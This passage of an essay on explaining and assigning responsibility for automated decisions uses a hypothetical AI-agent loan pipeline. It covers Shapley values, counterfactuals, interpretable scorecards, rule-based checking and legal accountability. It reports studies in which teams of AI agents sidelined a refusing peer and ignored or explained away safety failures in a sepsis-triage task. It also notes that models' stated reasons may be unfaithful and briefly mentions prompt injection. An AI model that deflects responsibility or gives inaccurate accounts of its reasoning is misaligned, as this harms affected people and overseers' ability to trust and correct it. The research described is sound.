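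Nair and colleagues instead use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the 50-point difference between scores of 70 and 20. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each fact with its average effect on the score.

| Order | Default adds | Short history adds |
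|---|---|---|
| Default first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Short history first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The default is therefore responsible for 30 points and the short history for 20. The shares always add up to the whole difference, and two facts that always contribute equally get equal shares. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these conditions and two others, which is much of its appeal. The calculation takes four runs of the scoring model for two facts, eight for three and over a million for twenty, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

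The scoring model needs a value for every input, so to calculate a score "without the default", the software has to replace the missing fact with something else. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, draws the replacement from a background dataset of other people, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes. The shares therefore always describe a comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) suggests reading them as explaining why this applicant got this score rather than the average score or that of a chosen reference case.

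The calculation above compared the applicant with people who had long credit histories and no defaults. Suppose the bank uses a different group, whose average score is also 20. Its members have even longer histories but have missed more payments. The applicant's default combined with their very long histories gives an average score of only 25. The applicant's short history combined with their patchier payment records gives 45. The shares are now:

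- Default: ½ × [(70 − 45) + (25 − 20)] = 15
- Short history: ½ × [(70 − 25) + (45 − 20)] = 35

The main reason for the refusal has switched from the default to the short history, although the applicant and the model have not changed. If the refusal letter gave only the main reason, that reason would now be "short credit history", and the applicant would have no cause to look for a default that the credit bureau had already deleted.

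Reversals like this seem to be common. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit applications and explained 400 refusals in each of five trials. They compared each refused applicant with people who had narrowly passed, first a random selection and then those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. The model's errors had a smaller effect. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed for only about 7%.

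In the most extreme case, the applicant had a recent, serious missed payment and was using 53% of their available credit. The first comparison group also used 53% on average, so missed payments explained the entire gap. Everyone in the second group had missed payments, but the group averaged only 27% credit use, so heavy credit use became the main reason.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that the comparison is part of the question, and that whoever asks should choose it openly. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give the example of a student asking why their work got a B+, for whom the useful comparison is with work that got an A−, not with everything the class handed in. They also explained a loan refusal by a model trained on Lending Club data. Compared with all applicants, the person's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio seemed to have no effect. Compared with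 accepted applicants, all three counted against them, although the number of recently opened accounts was the biggest factor in both comparisons.

This reply works up to a point. If the bank fixes its comparison group in advance and states it in every refusal letter, it can't pick whichever group gives the least awkward reason, and the applicant knows what the reason means. But somebody still has to choose the group, and the mathematics doesn't help with that. Sudjianto and Burakov call the choice a policy decision. They note that the official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on explaining credit refusals, describes comparisons both with people at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

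The bank would have to disclose other choices as well. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a hypothetical lending case in which the model stays the same, but a woman's age seems important if the explanation uses her exact age and less important if it first sorts ages into ranges.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and is told that they would have got it with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of these aims requires knowing how the model works internally.

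A computer can find a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the application that produces the desired score. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the real application. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, and add up the results. This makes a change in income comparable with a change in the length of a credit history. It also favours altering a few facts over altering many slightly, which makes the result easier to explain.

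The loan case has two simple counterfactuals. The score would have been 30 without the default, or 40 with a longer history. Both scores are below the cut-off of 60, so both counterfactuals are true and neither is the single reason for the refusal. The first is more useful to the applicant, who can contest the decision because the default no longer exists. To act on the second, they would have to wait a few years. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals for similar reasons, since the closest one may be of little use to the recipient.

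The search can also produce counterfactuals that no real person could match. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a black student made the student white, which was evidence that the network treated black students differently. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the things the decision depended on.

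### A model's own stated reasons

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals are easiest to use on a model that turns a list of facts into a number. The agents that summarised and checked the file are language models, and the obvious way to get an explanation from a language model is to give it the original material and its answer, then ask for the reason. This requires no comparison group or distance measure, and anyone can read the resulting paragraph.

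But the paragraph is also an output of the model, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches whatever produced the first answer. If an investigator asked the checking agent why it passed the applicant's file, the agent might reply that the credit file was complete and up to date. That would sound plausible, but the record of step 5 shows that the agent never had a date to check.

Experiments should determine whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful, as they should for the other three methods. Debevoise says these reasons almost certainly won't be accurate, because the model is not conscious and does not know how it makes decisions. The warning is sensible, but the argument is weak, because something can report accurately without being conscious, as a car's fuel gauge usually does.

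### Reasons for the person who decides

Applicants and investigators need explanations after a decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the human who approves an AI system's recommendation also needs one, before deciding. Without it, that person may not be morally responsible for the result, and there may be nobody else who is. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

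Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who uses software to help select candidates. The software recommends against April, a black woman, because of a hidden bias. An independent body has accredited the software, so Herbert has good grounds to trust it, and he turns April down. He knows he is rejecting her but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues rely on the common view in philosophy that people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. On this view, Herbert isn't responsible for the discrimination.

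In a second version, Herbert had already put April among his top three candidates. The software's output may reflect bias, or it may reflect something he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If he can't see the reasons for the output, he can't tell which, and whatever he does is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that the software adds nothing when its output matches Herbert's judgement, and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when it differs, which is the only time it could improve his decision. If the software gave its reasons, he could weigh them against his own. Even indirect clues would help. If he saw that the software gave great weight to April's university and postcode, he might realise that they were standing in for her race.

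The dilemma is slightly overstated, since agreement from an independent source can reasonably make someone more confident. The point about disagreement is stronger, and it applies to the credit officer at step 6, who saw only "70, refuse" and had nothing to question. If the screen had shown "main reason: default", and the officer had been given more than nine seconds, they could have asked the credit bureau whether the default still stood, and it would be much easier to blame them for not asking. If the bank had chosen the other comparison group, the screen would have shown "main reason: short credit history", and the officer would probably have confirmed the refusal with a clear conscience.

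Baum and colleagues want explanations to take the form people use with each other, naming the main considerations, how strong they were, and whether each counted for or against the decision. They think LIME is a good starting point because it picks out the most important inputs, which someone can then turn into reasons. They are less keen on counterfactuals. If Herbert learns that the software would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale to admit her, he can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or just cancelled the credit she would have got for a Yale degree. Similarly, a loan officer who reads "Without the default, you would have been accepted" can't tell whether the default was damning in itself or mainly made the short history look worse.

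### One step out of seven

Every explanation of the score of 70 covers only step 4, which worked properly. The summary listed a default, and the scoring model penalised it as the bank intended. An explanation that cites the default could be entirely faithful without revealing anything about the retrieval of the old file at step 2, the loss of the date at step 3, the failed check at step 5 or the hasty confirmation at step 6.

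Naming the default might still be enough for the applicant to get the refusal overturned. The bank's engineers would know that the scoring model had received bad data, but not whether to repair the retrieval tool, the summariser or the checking agent. They could ask the summariser and the checking agent for their reasons, but each would give a separate explanation that might be inaccurate, and the engineers would still have to work out how the steps fitted together.

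Counterfactuals may offer a way around this. Wachter and colleagues observe that early AI programs explained their advice by citing conditions such as high inflation, but relied on somebody having already judged inflation to be high. A counterfactual can cover the whole process, including that judgement. The bank could treat its seven-step system as one black box, give it the current credit file instead of the outdated copy, and see whether it still refused the loan. If it didn't, the refusal depended on the outdated file, though the bank would have to test the later steps separately to learn which of them should have caught the problem.

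This also depends on records made at the time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues advise designers to store the data from each decision so that someone can probe it later.

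## The case for models whose reasoning can be checked

The bank could avoid the argument over comparison groups by replacing its scoring model with one that people can read. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it. For tables of facts about people, this usually means using few terms, since a person can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

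### Rudin's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation produced by a separate method can't always match the black-box model. If it did, it would be an equivalent model that people can read, and nobody would need the black box.
2. When the data are tables of meaningful facts, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, even for high-stakes decisions.
3. Organisations should therefore use the simple model, whose explanation is its own calculation.

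Rudin's first premise is that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group their case is in.

An imitation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on a fact the model never received, so even close agreement between the two isn't enough to show how the model decides. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica built a simple model to imitate it, found that race mattered in the imitation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

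The first premise shows that an imitation of the model must be wrong somewhere, but not that it is wrong about this applicant. The premise also doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model. The bank gets "The score would have been 30 without the default" by running the model, so that statement is exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the lender can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant to make. That matters to someone planning a second application, but much less to an investigator.

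To support the second premise, Rudin returns to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box models. Rudin suspects that such cases are common because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one.

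Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a milder proposal, organisations that introduce a black-box model would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### A score that anyone can add up

Four lines of points are enough to reproduce the bank's scoring model exactly:

| Line | Points | This applicant |
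|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 20 | 20 |
| Default on the credit file | 20 | 20 |
| Short credit history | 10 | 10 |
| Both a default and a short history | 20 | 20 |
| Total (the bank refuses above 60) | | 70 |

The completed sheet records step 4 and shows the full calculation, so the bank doesn't need to explain the score separately. The applicant can cross out the default, which removes 40 points, and see that the bank should have accepted them with the remaining 30. Nobody has to choose a comparison group. The sheet doesn't settle how to divide the last 20 points between the default and the short history, but the applicant can check the refusal without dividing them.

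Because the cut-off is 60, the sheet amounts to a single rule: refuse anyone with both a default and a short history. Rudin also discusses models with many such rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and suggests that the lender need show the applicant only one rule that applied. But if more than one applied, the applicant might correct the first problem and be refused again because of another, so the lender should list every rule that applied.

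A computer can learn the points from past loans. It looks for the sheet that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of lines

where λ is the price of an extra line. If λ is 0.01, a new line has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers, but Rudin reports that software can solve a close variant within minutes for a moderate number of facts.

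Short sheets also have fewer entries to get wrong. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain a mistake. But the loan decision went wrong even with only two facts, and the sheet, like any explanation of step 4, leaves out the steps that failed. A box for the date of the credit file would have helped more than any change to the scoring, because the officer would have seen that the box was empty.

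### How much accuracy is lost

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The standard interpretable model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower and converts the total into a probability of default. No other method has displaced it in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), even though a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found that combinations of many models scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher.

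*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, then varies the amount of data and the share of defaults. CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, are black boxes.

| Condition | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
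|---|---|---|---|
| Only 750 borrowers | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

In these tests, the loss was largest where defaults were fairly common. In the middle row, out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, CatBoost ranks about 54 more pairs correctly than logistic regression. With little data or very few defaults, the two are nearly level, though TabPFN-3 stays ahead. Logistic regression was better at estimating how many borrowers would default overall. Its average error was 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. Banks can correct this kind of error by recalibrating the model.

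Rudin could fairly object that logistic regression is not the best interpretable model. Generalised additive models draw a separate curve for each fact and add up the results, so they can capture patterns such as a risk that falls with age and then rises again. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is less favourable to Rudin. Its black box scored 0.917 and an additive model scored 0.900, and it concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well.

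Good results for additive models may not carry over to a four-line points score. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that points-based scores are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models, so a points score has much less freedom to fit the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In those tests, an algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree was slightly less accurate than the ordinary method and took about 100 times as long to train.

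Rudin's best reply is that these comparisons hold the data fixed. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, they found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. A bank might benefit similarly if an analyst noticed that a model's line for defaults did not account for when the credit bureau last updated the file.

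So the second premise is roughly true for additive models and holds less well for short scorecards. Where some accuracy is lost, the conclusion also requires the premise that being able to check a decision is worth a few more mistakes. Applicants have an interest in being able to check decisions, but a less accurate model also refuses more people who would have repaid.

One compromise is to make only the last stage of a complex model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that makes each prediction by taking a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights people can inspect. It was right 82.88% of the time across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the black-box model it was based on. An applicant refused a loan could learn which past borrowers counted against them, but a neural network would still have determined which borrowers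 resembled the applicant.

### Letting rules make the decision

A scorecard can replace the scoring model, but not the language models that wrote the summary and checked the file, because nobody can reduce a language model to four lines of points. Some researchers are trying to read language models' internal activity. Others give the models less to decide. In Sterling's design, for example, agents propose changes and explicit rules determine whether they are approved.

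Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, applied this idea to insurance claims. Their system, Autonomous Trustworthy Agents, works as follows:

1. Before any claims arrive, a large language model translates the insurance policy, which runs to 20 to 50 pages, into formal logic. Experts can check and correct the translation.
2. When a customer makes a claim, a smaller language model turns it into facts in the same notation. "Alice is the sister of Bob" becomes is_sister(ALICE, BOB).
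3. A theorem prover, a program that checks what follows from a set of statements, assumes that the policy does not cover the claim. If this contradicts the facts and rules, the claim is covered, and the prover returns a minimal set of facts and rules that prove it.
4. If there is no contradiction, the system refuses the claim. The prover returns a counterexample, a situation that fits all the facts and rules but in which the claim isn't covered.

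Peer and Stabinger compared the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that extracts its facts, working alone and reasoning at length.

| Share of claims decided correctly | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| ATA | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |

This comparison slightly favors ATA, because the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated the policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 76.5% on the travel claims, better than ATA. Peer and Stabinger then corrected the translated travel policy by hand, without looking at the test claims. They compared it with the original, restored missing clauses and tightened vague definitions, which raised ATA's score to 87.2%. Newer language models might well do better unaided, but they still wouldn't provide a proof.

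After the corrections, the system still got about one travel claim in eight wrong, and each wrong decision came with a valid proof or counterexample. A proof guarantees that the decision follows from the facts and rules, but the language model may have extracted the wrong facts. Peer and Stabinger warn that bias can still enter during extraction. They call the system immune to prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in a text) because an attacker can't change the rules. They accept that an attacker might change the facts, though, and that may be enough for a dishonest claimant.

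In the loan run, a prover would have caught the missing date. Suppose the bank may refuse an applicant only if it can prove that they have a default on a credit file at most 30 days old. The undated summary can't prove this, so the bank could not refuse. If the bank instead had to prove that an applicant was acceptable, the same missing date would count against the applicant, so whoever decides what the system must prove also decides who loses when information is missing. ATA works in the second way, so the customer loses if the language model misses a fact that a claim depends on.

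If the language model had made up a date, or had mistaken the day of the retrieval for the date of the file, the prover would have produced a valid proof from a false fact. This error is easier to investigate, though, because a person can compare the extracted date with the original file and see that they differ, without knowing why the model got it wrong. The comparison is harder for facts that involve judgement, such as whether a claimant was "seriously injured", and Peer and Stabinger suggest sending a case to a human whenever the proof depends on such a fact.

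### Asking for a justification instead

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree with Rudin that LIME and Shapley values only rationalise a model's decisions. They also favour interpretable models where these work, but doubt that such models can replace large ones trained on text or images. They therefore propose asking whether a decision was justified rather than what produced it.

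Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His wish to find out explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. They think the law already deals mostly with normative reasons. An American appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons were sound, not what motivated that judge.

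Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has put 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. To justify his place, someone would have to weigh his need, his chances of a successful transplant and his expected years of good health against those of other patients. They then suppose that the first 50 places all went to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom is black, and they find it hard to see how his place could be justified.

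This verdict on one decision relies heavily on the pattern across all 100 patients, but a single decision can be wrong even when the overall pattern is sound. The bank's policy of refusing people with a default and a short history might be justified, and its refusals might be fair on the whole, while this refusal was wrong. A test of justifiability can catch the error if someone asks about the single refusal and knows the true facts, because there was no good reason to turn away an applicant with no default and a true score of 30. That may be enough for the applicant, but the bank still wouldn't know which step to repair.

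Even if we judge decisions by whether they can be justified, we sometimes still need to know what caused them. Babic and colleagues suggest that we may want to rule out race as a factor in any decision, whatever the consequences. To check whether race was a factor, we have to know what produced the decision. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan because of their race, and their income is also too low to qualify. The low income would justify the refusal, but the model still discriminated, and nobody could discover this by examining the applicant's income. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception for judges, since an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

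The comparison with appeal judges also assumes a written opinion and a trial record to review. A black-box model produces no such opinion, so someone at the bank would have to supply the reasons, and a reviewer would need records to check that the facts behind them were true. Babic and colleagues say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy. To identify those people, the applicant would need either evidence about the individual steps or a rule that assigns responsibility for those steps in advance.

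## The case for holding people and organisations responsible instead of steps

If the bank is responsible for everything its loan system does, it must correct a wrongful refusal whichever step caused it. People who favour this approach think that searching for a responsible step is often misguided, because only people and organisations can pay compensation or apologise, and sometimes no single step went wrong.

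### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

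Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

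Moffatt won even though nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it could have been a language model that invented the policy or a script that nobody had updated. Rivers only had to find that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the answer was misleading because the airline had not taken reasonable care, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

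The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline's case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. If tribunals treat missing evidence this way, organisations have a reason to keep good records even when claimants can win without them.

This was a single small claim, and the mistake was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which contradicted the page it linked to. The loan applicant is in a similar position once the credit bureau confirms that it deleted the default. But an applicant who suspects that the bank scores women more harshly than men can't tell from one refusal letter. They would need evidence from inside the system to show that the bank had done anything wrong.

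### Teams of agents in which no step is at fault

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three reasons why investigators fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or there may be no decisive step to find because the harm emerged from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this last problem "diffuse causation" and say investigators can then attribute the harm only to all the participating agents together.

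Experiments suggest that teams of agents behave less ethically than the same model working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents business tasks that raised ethical problems. One task was to raise a regional bank's profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had once raised its own through discriminatory lending. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of that difference arose because single agents refused more tasks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. When one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

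*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens. In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would alone bring the average cost to $1,080 per patient.

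Srinivasan and colleagues gave the whole job to a single agent in some runs. In others, a manager agent split it among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. They tested five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

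Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what the teams did differently. It noted whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Each coder tended to stay within its own part of the program, and some that saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

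The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of each gain disappears after adjusting for the three behaviours.

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
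| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was an ordinary coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible did not reliably help. Neither did adding reviewers, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. This suggests that step 5 of the loan run, in which an agent reviews a single file prepared by another agent, may not be a reliable safeguard. A safety lead for that system could compare the refusal with the original credit file and send the case back to any earlier step.

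The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis experiment. In building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, single agents beat teams by 12.4 points, but the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of that gap, which could be due to chance. Adding a safety lead alone gained 1.5 points, while adding both a lead and a specification gained 8.5. Even in the sepsis experiment, the percentages in the last column are correlations, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the set-ups at random but could not assign the behaviours. They also tested only Claude models.

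Still, the sepsis result is a good argument for assigning responsibility to a role. If eight coders each write a sound piece of code and nobody runs the whole program, an investigator will struggle to say which of them caused the deaths. Once one coder has the job of running it, a failure to do so is easy to identify. The result doesn't support punishing agents, however. The safety lead helped because its instructions changed what it did, without any threat of punishment.

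### Assigning responsibility in advance

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations decide who will answer for a system before it fails. They would attach accountability to roles, system owners and the people who approve actions, so that it doesn't depend on finding a decisive step afterwards. The bank might divide it like this:

| Role | Answers for | Needs the power to |
|---|---|---|
| Head of credit data | The age of the files that agents retrieve | Block old copies |
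| Head of credit risk | The cut-off and the automated checks | Suspend automatic recommendations |
| Head of operations | The officers' workload and what their screens show | Slow the queue |
| Owner of the loan system | Every wrongful refusal, including any that the other roles don't cover | Shut the system down |

The last row deals with diffuse causation, since the owner answers for a wrongful refusal even if every step was reasonable. The third column matters as much as the second, because a bank could name an owner who has no real control over the system and so arrange in advance for somebody to take the blame. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead knew what the finished program was supposed to do and could change any part of it, and a human owner needs the same knowledge and authority.

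Naming owners is enough while all the agents belong to one bank. When agents from several firms deal with each other, an injured person may not know whose agent harmed them. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out that someone could watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. They argue that legal redress depends on two links. The first connects the harmful action to an agent, for example through the agent's digital signature on each request. The second connects the agent to its legal principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts, usually through a register. A court or other legal proceeding then combines the two links.

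Either link can fail on its own. Suppose the bank's mortgage and personal-loan departments run their agents through one shared account. The log may show which agent passed a file, but not which department authorised it. Reid and colleagues list shared accounts among the common causes of this failure, along with agents that serve several people without recording whom each task was for. They recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, tied to a named owner.

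The second link does not have to be public. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations involved in the project, describe a Chinese national system designed to launch in the third quarter of 2026. One government agency knows people's verified identities, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither agency can identify an agent's principal alone, so a legal authority has to compel both. He and colleagues concede that this offers no protection from a state that is willing to compel both agencies.

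They also warn that a definite principal may not be the responsible one. A lender could register its agents in the name of a subsidiary with no money. Both links would then work, but they would lead the applicant to a company that can't pay. Someone would still have to show who controlled the agents and profited from them.

### Whom people blame

One reason to settle responsibility in advance is that people's instinctive judgements of blame depend on who else was involved. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by failing to swerve and the second by failing to intervene.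 Participants rated how much each driver deserved blame and how far each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The table gives the average of the two ratings.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine got a lower rating for the same mistake if it shared the car with a human. The effect didn't come from general leniency towards machines. In another story, where the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants rated the second driver nearly the same whether it was a machine (84) or a human (87).

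In the loan run, as in the third row, software did most of the work and got it wrong, and a human who could have stopped it didn't. If people judge loans as they judge crashes, they will blame the officer more than the software. Awad and colleagues thought that juries might therefore be too lenient with car makers, and that governments might have to set safety standards instead of relying on lawsuits. But these were short stories about driving, and the data date from 2017, when few people had used a capable AI system. The difference also disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five.

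Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that people will blame the software too much. They cite experiments in which participants blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues think post-hoc explanations could make this worse. We blame people partly for acting on bad reasons, so a program that produces reasons for its decisions looks like something that can deserve blame. Explanations may also make the program seem more capable and its decisions more deliberate. A company could exploit this by emphasising what "the algorithm" decided and why.

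The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments they cite show that people blame machines whether or not the machines explain themselves. A direct test would show two groups the same harmful decision, one with an explanation and one without, and compare how much each group blames the company. It's also unclear whether people who blame a machine blame its maker less. In a second study, Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about its manufacturer, and the two got similar ratings.

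Lima and colleagues are also concerned that explanations can shift responsibility to the person the decision was about. In the loan case, "Without the default, you would have been accepted" sounds as though the applicant could have prevented the refusal by paying their debts. But the default was no longer on their credit file, and only the bank could have retrieved a current copy.

### The officer as a crumple zone

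The officer may become the "moral crumple zone" that Porter and colleagues warned about, taking the blame for a wider system's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral one protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to blaming them alone,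 because designers had built a control room that misled them and managers had chosen to keep running a plant with a filter that kept clogging.

The credit officer's screen was similarly misleading because its summary had no date. How much the officer is at fault for spending only nine seconds on the file depends on the workload. If the bank assigns 3,000 files to an eight-hour shift, the officer has an average of 9.6 seconds for each and was working at the speed the bank required. With 60 files, the average is eight minutes, and the officer would need to explain why the review was so short.

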